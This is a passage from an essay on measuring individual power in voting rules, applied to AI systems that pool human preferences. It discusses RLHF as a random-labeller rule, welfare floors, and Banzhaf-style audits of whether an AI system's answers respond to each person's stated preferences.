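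Heitzig and Potham suggest that power could be a constraint on a system that pursues some other aim. For example, the system might assist one user, but only through actions that aren't expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. They warn that some constraints of this kind may be impossible to meet. The constraint also wouldn't stop the exchange of votes for light switches, because the exchange raises combined power.

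Designers could protect each person's right to vote, but that wouldn't guarantee influence, as Luxembourg's vote in the 1958 council shows. A right to a minimum chance of being pivotal would be stronger, but enforcing it would require agreeing on a model of how other people vote.

Someone would also have to decide which rights to protect. Heitzig and Potham defend their strong concern for a person's last bit of power by appealing to minimal individual rights. But they chose a measure of power based on the structure of the world partly because lists of fundamental capabilities are hard to draw up, and a list of rights would raise the same difficulty.

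**Scoring groups.** In a footnote on measuring a group's power by its shared goals, Heitzig and Potham also suggest basing the total on the scores of every possible group. A committee of five has 31 groups, counting single members and the whole committee. With the same settings as before, the aggregate is −4.31 for equal votes, −4.71 for the weighted rule, −4.95 for a result announced in advance and −5.25 for a dictator. Scoring groups therefore corrects the preference for cancelling the vote.

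This remedy fails in a large electorate. In a population of a million, nearly every group contains about half the people. If everyone outside such a group votes by coin flip, the group can almost always decide the result by voting together. If only a thousand of the million people may vote, nearly every group still contains about 500 of those thousand and can still almost always decide. Taking the vote away from 999,000 people therefore leaves the aggregate practically the same.

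Scoring only the whole population doesn't distinguish the three rules either, because the five committee members acting together have one bit under each, including the dictatorship. Moon and Boudreaux's coalition measures do distinguish them, since the smallest decisive group has three members under equal votes, two under the weighted rule and one under the dictator. But these measures describe how concentrated power is, and designers who wanted a single number to maximise would have to choose which groups to count and how much weight to give each.

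### AI systems that pool people's preferences

Some AI systems make collective decisions themselves, by combining many people's preferences into one way of behaving. For example, developers commonly train chatbots on human feedback by having people compare pairs of answers and training the model on all the comparisons together.

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, worked out which voting rule this amounts to. They assume each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, and that the questions used in training resemble those the system meets later. On average, the trained system then has the same effect on people as one that picks a random labeller for each question and follows that labeller's choice.

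If N people label equally many answers, each therefore decides one Nth of them on average. Five people would have a β of 0.2 each, compared with 0.375 under majority voting. Their aggregate P would be −2.80, slightly below that of the committee in which one member has three votes. One advantage of the random choice is that a labeller's influence is 1/N whatever the others prefer, so it can be calculated without modelling the other voters. Each person's influence also equals that under majority voting when every yes share is equally likely. In a large electorate, it is far below that under majority voting only if people vote yes or no independently with equal probability.

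Equal influence doesn't ensure that everyone does well. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several ways of combining preferences on four sets of real choices, including judgments of chatbot answers by 2,387 people. Both pooling feedback and maximising total welfare left some of these people worse off than a system that chose its answers at random.

The researchers then set a floor below which nobody's welfare could fall, and met it by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise drop below it. This worked, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, and a few people accounted for most of the decrease. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe the reverse constraint, which limits how much any person's participation may harm everyone else by reducing the weight of those who cause the harm. One constraint can raise a person's weight while the other lowers it, for example when that person belongs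 to a small minority with strong and unusual preferences.

Welfare floors protect people's satisfaction, which can depend on luck as well as influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues' option set is a better starting point for measuring influence. It is the menu, in Basteck and Lojkine's sense, of effects a person can have on the system's behaviour. Wojtowicz and colleagues use option sets to identify systems that people can't manipulate by misreporting, but the size of a person's option set would also show how much say they have.

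Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, take a broader view, which they call collective control of AI. They treat any AI system as a voting rule that takes a question and the stated preferences of everyone affected and returns an answer. Standard conditions from voting theory can then serve as tests of the system. One of them, anonymity, requires the system to treat people equally, but they point out that a system can pass this test by ignoring everybody.

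They see more promise in a condition called participation, which requires that nobody do worse by stating their preferences than by staying silent. But a system that ignores everybody also meets this condition, because stating a preference changes nothing. A test based on the Banzhaf measure would detect such a system. An auditor could change one person's stated preferences, keep the question and everybody else's preferences the same, and count how often the answer changes. The answer would never change if the system ignored everybody.

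Such an audit would have to allow for randomness, because a chatbot often gives different answers to the same question. The auditor could fix the random choices or compare many answers from before and after the change. They would also need to decide which differences matter, since otherwise a person who could change only the punctuation would seem influential.

Bachmann and colleagues propose replacing pass-or-fail conditions with rates, such as how often a system breaks a condition across a set of test questions. They also ask whether a system repeatedly neglects the same people, and whether a group making up a tenth of those affected can influence at least a tenth of the decisions. They allow for giving more weight to people a decision affects more, which rules out strict anonymity.

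Their formal model doesn't include the company that controls the system as a participant, because the company sets the voting rule. The company can therefore decide which questions people's preferences affect and which answers the system may give. This is the same kind of agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe. An audit that covered only the other participants could find that they all had equal influence, even though the company settled the most important choices itself.
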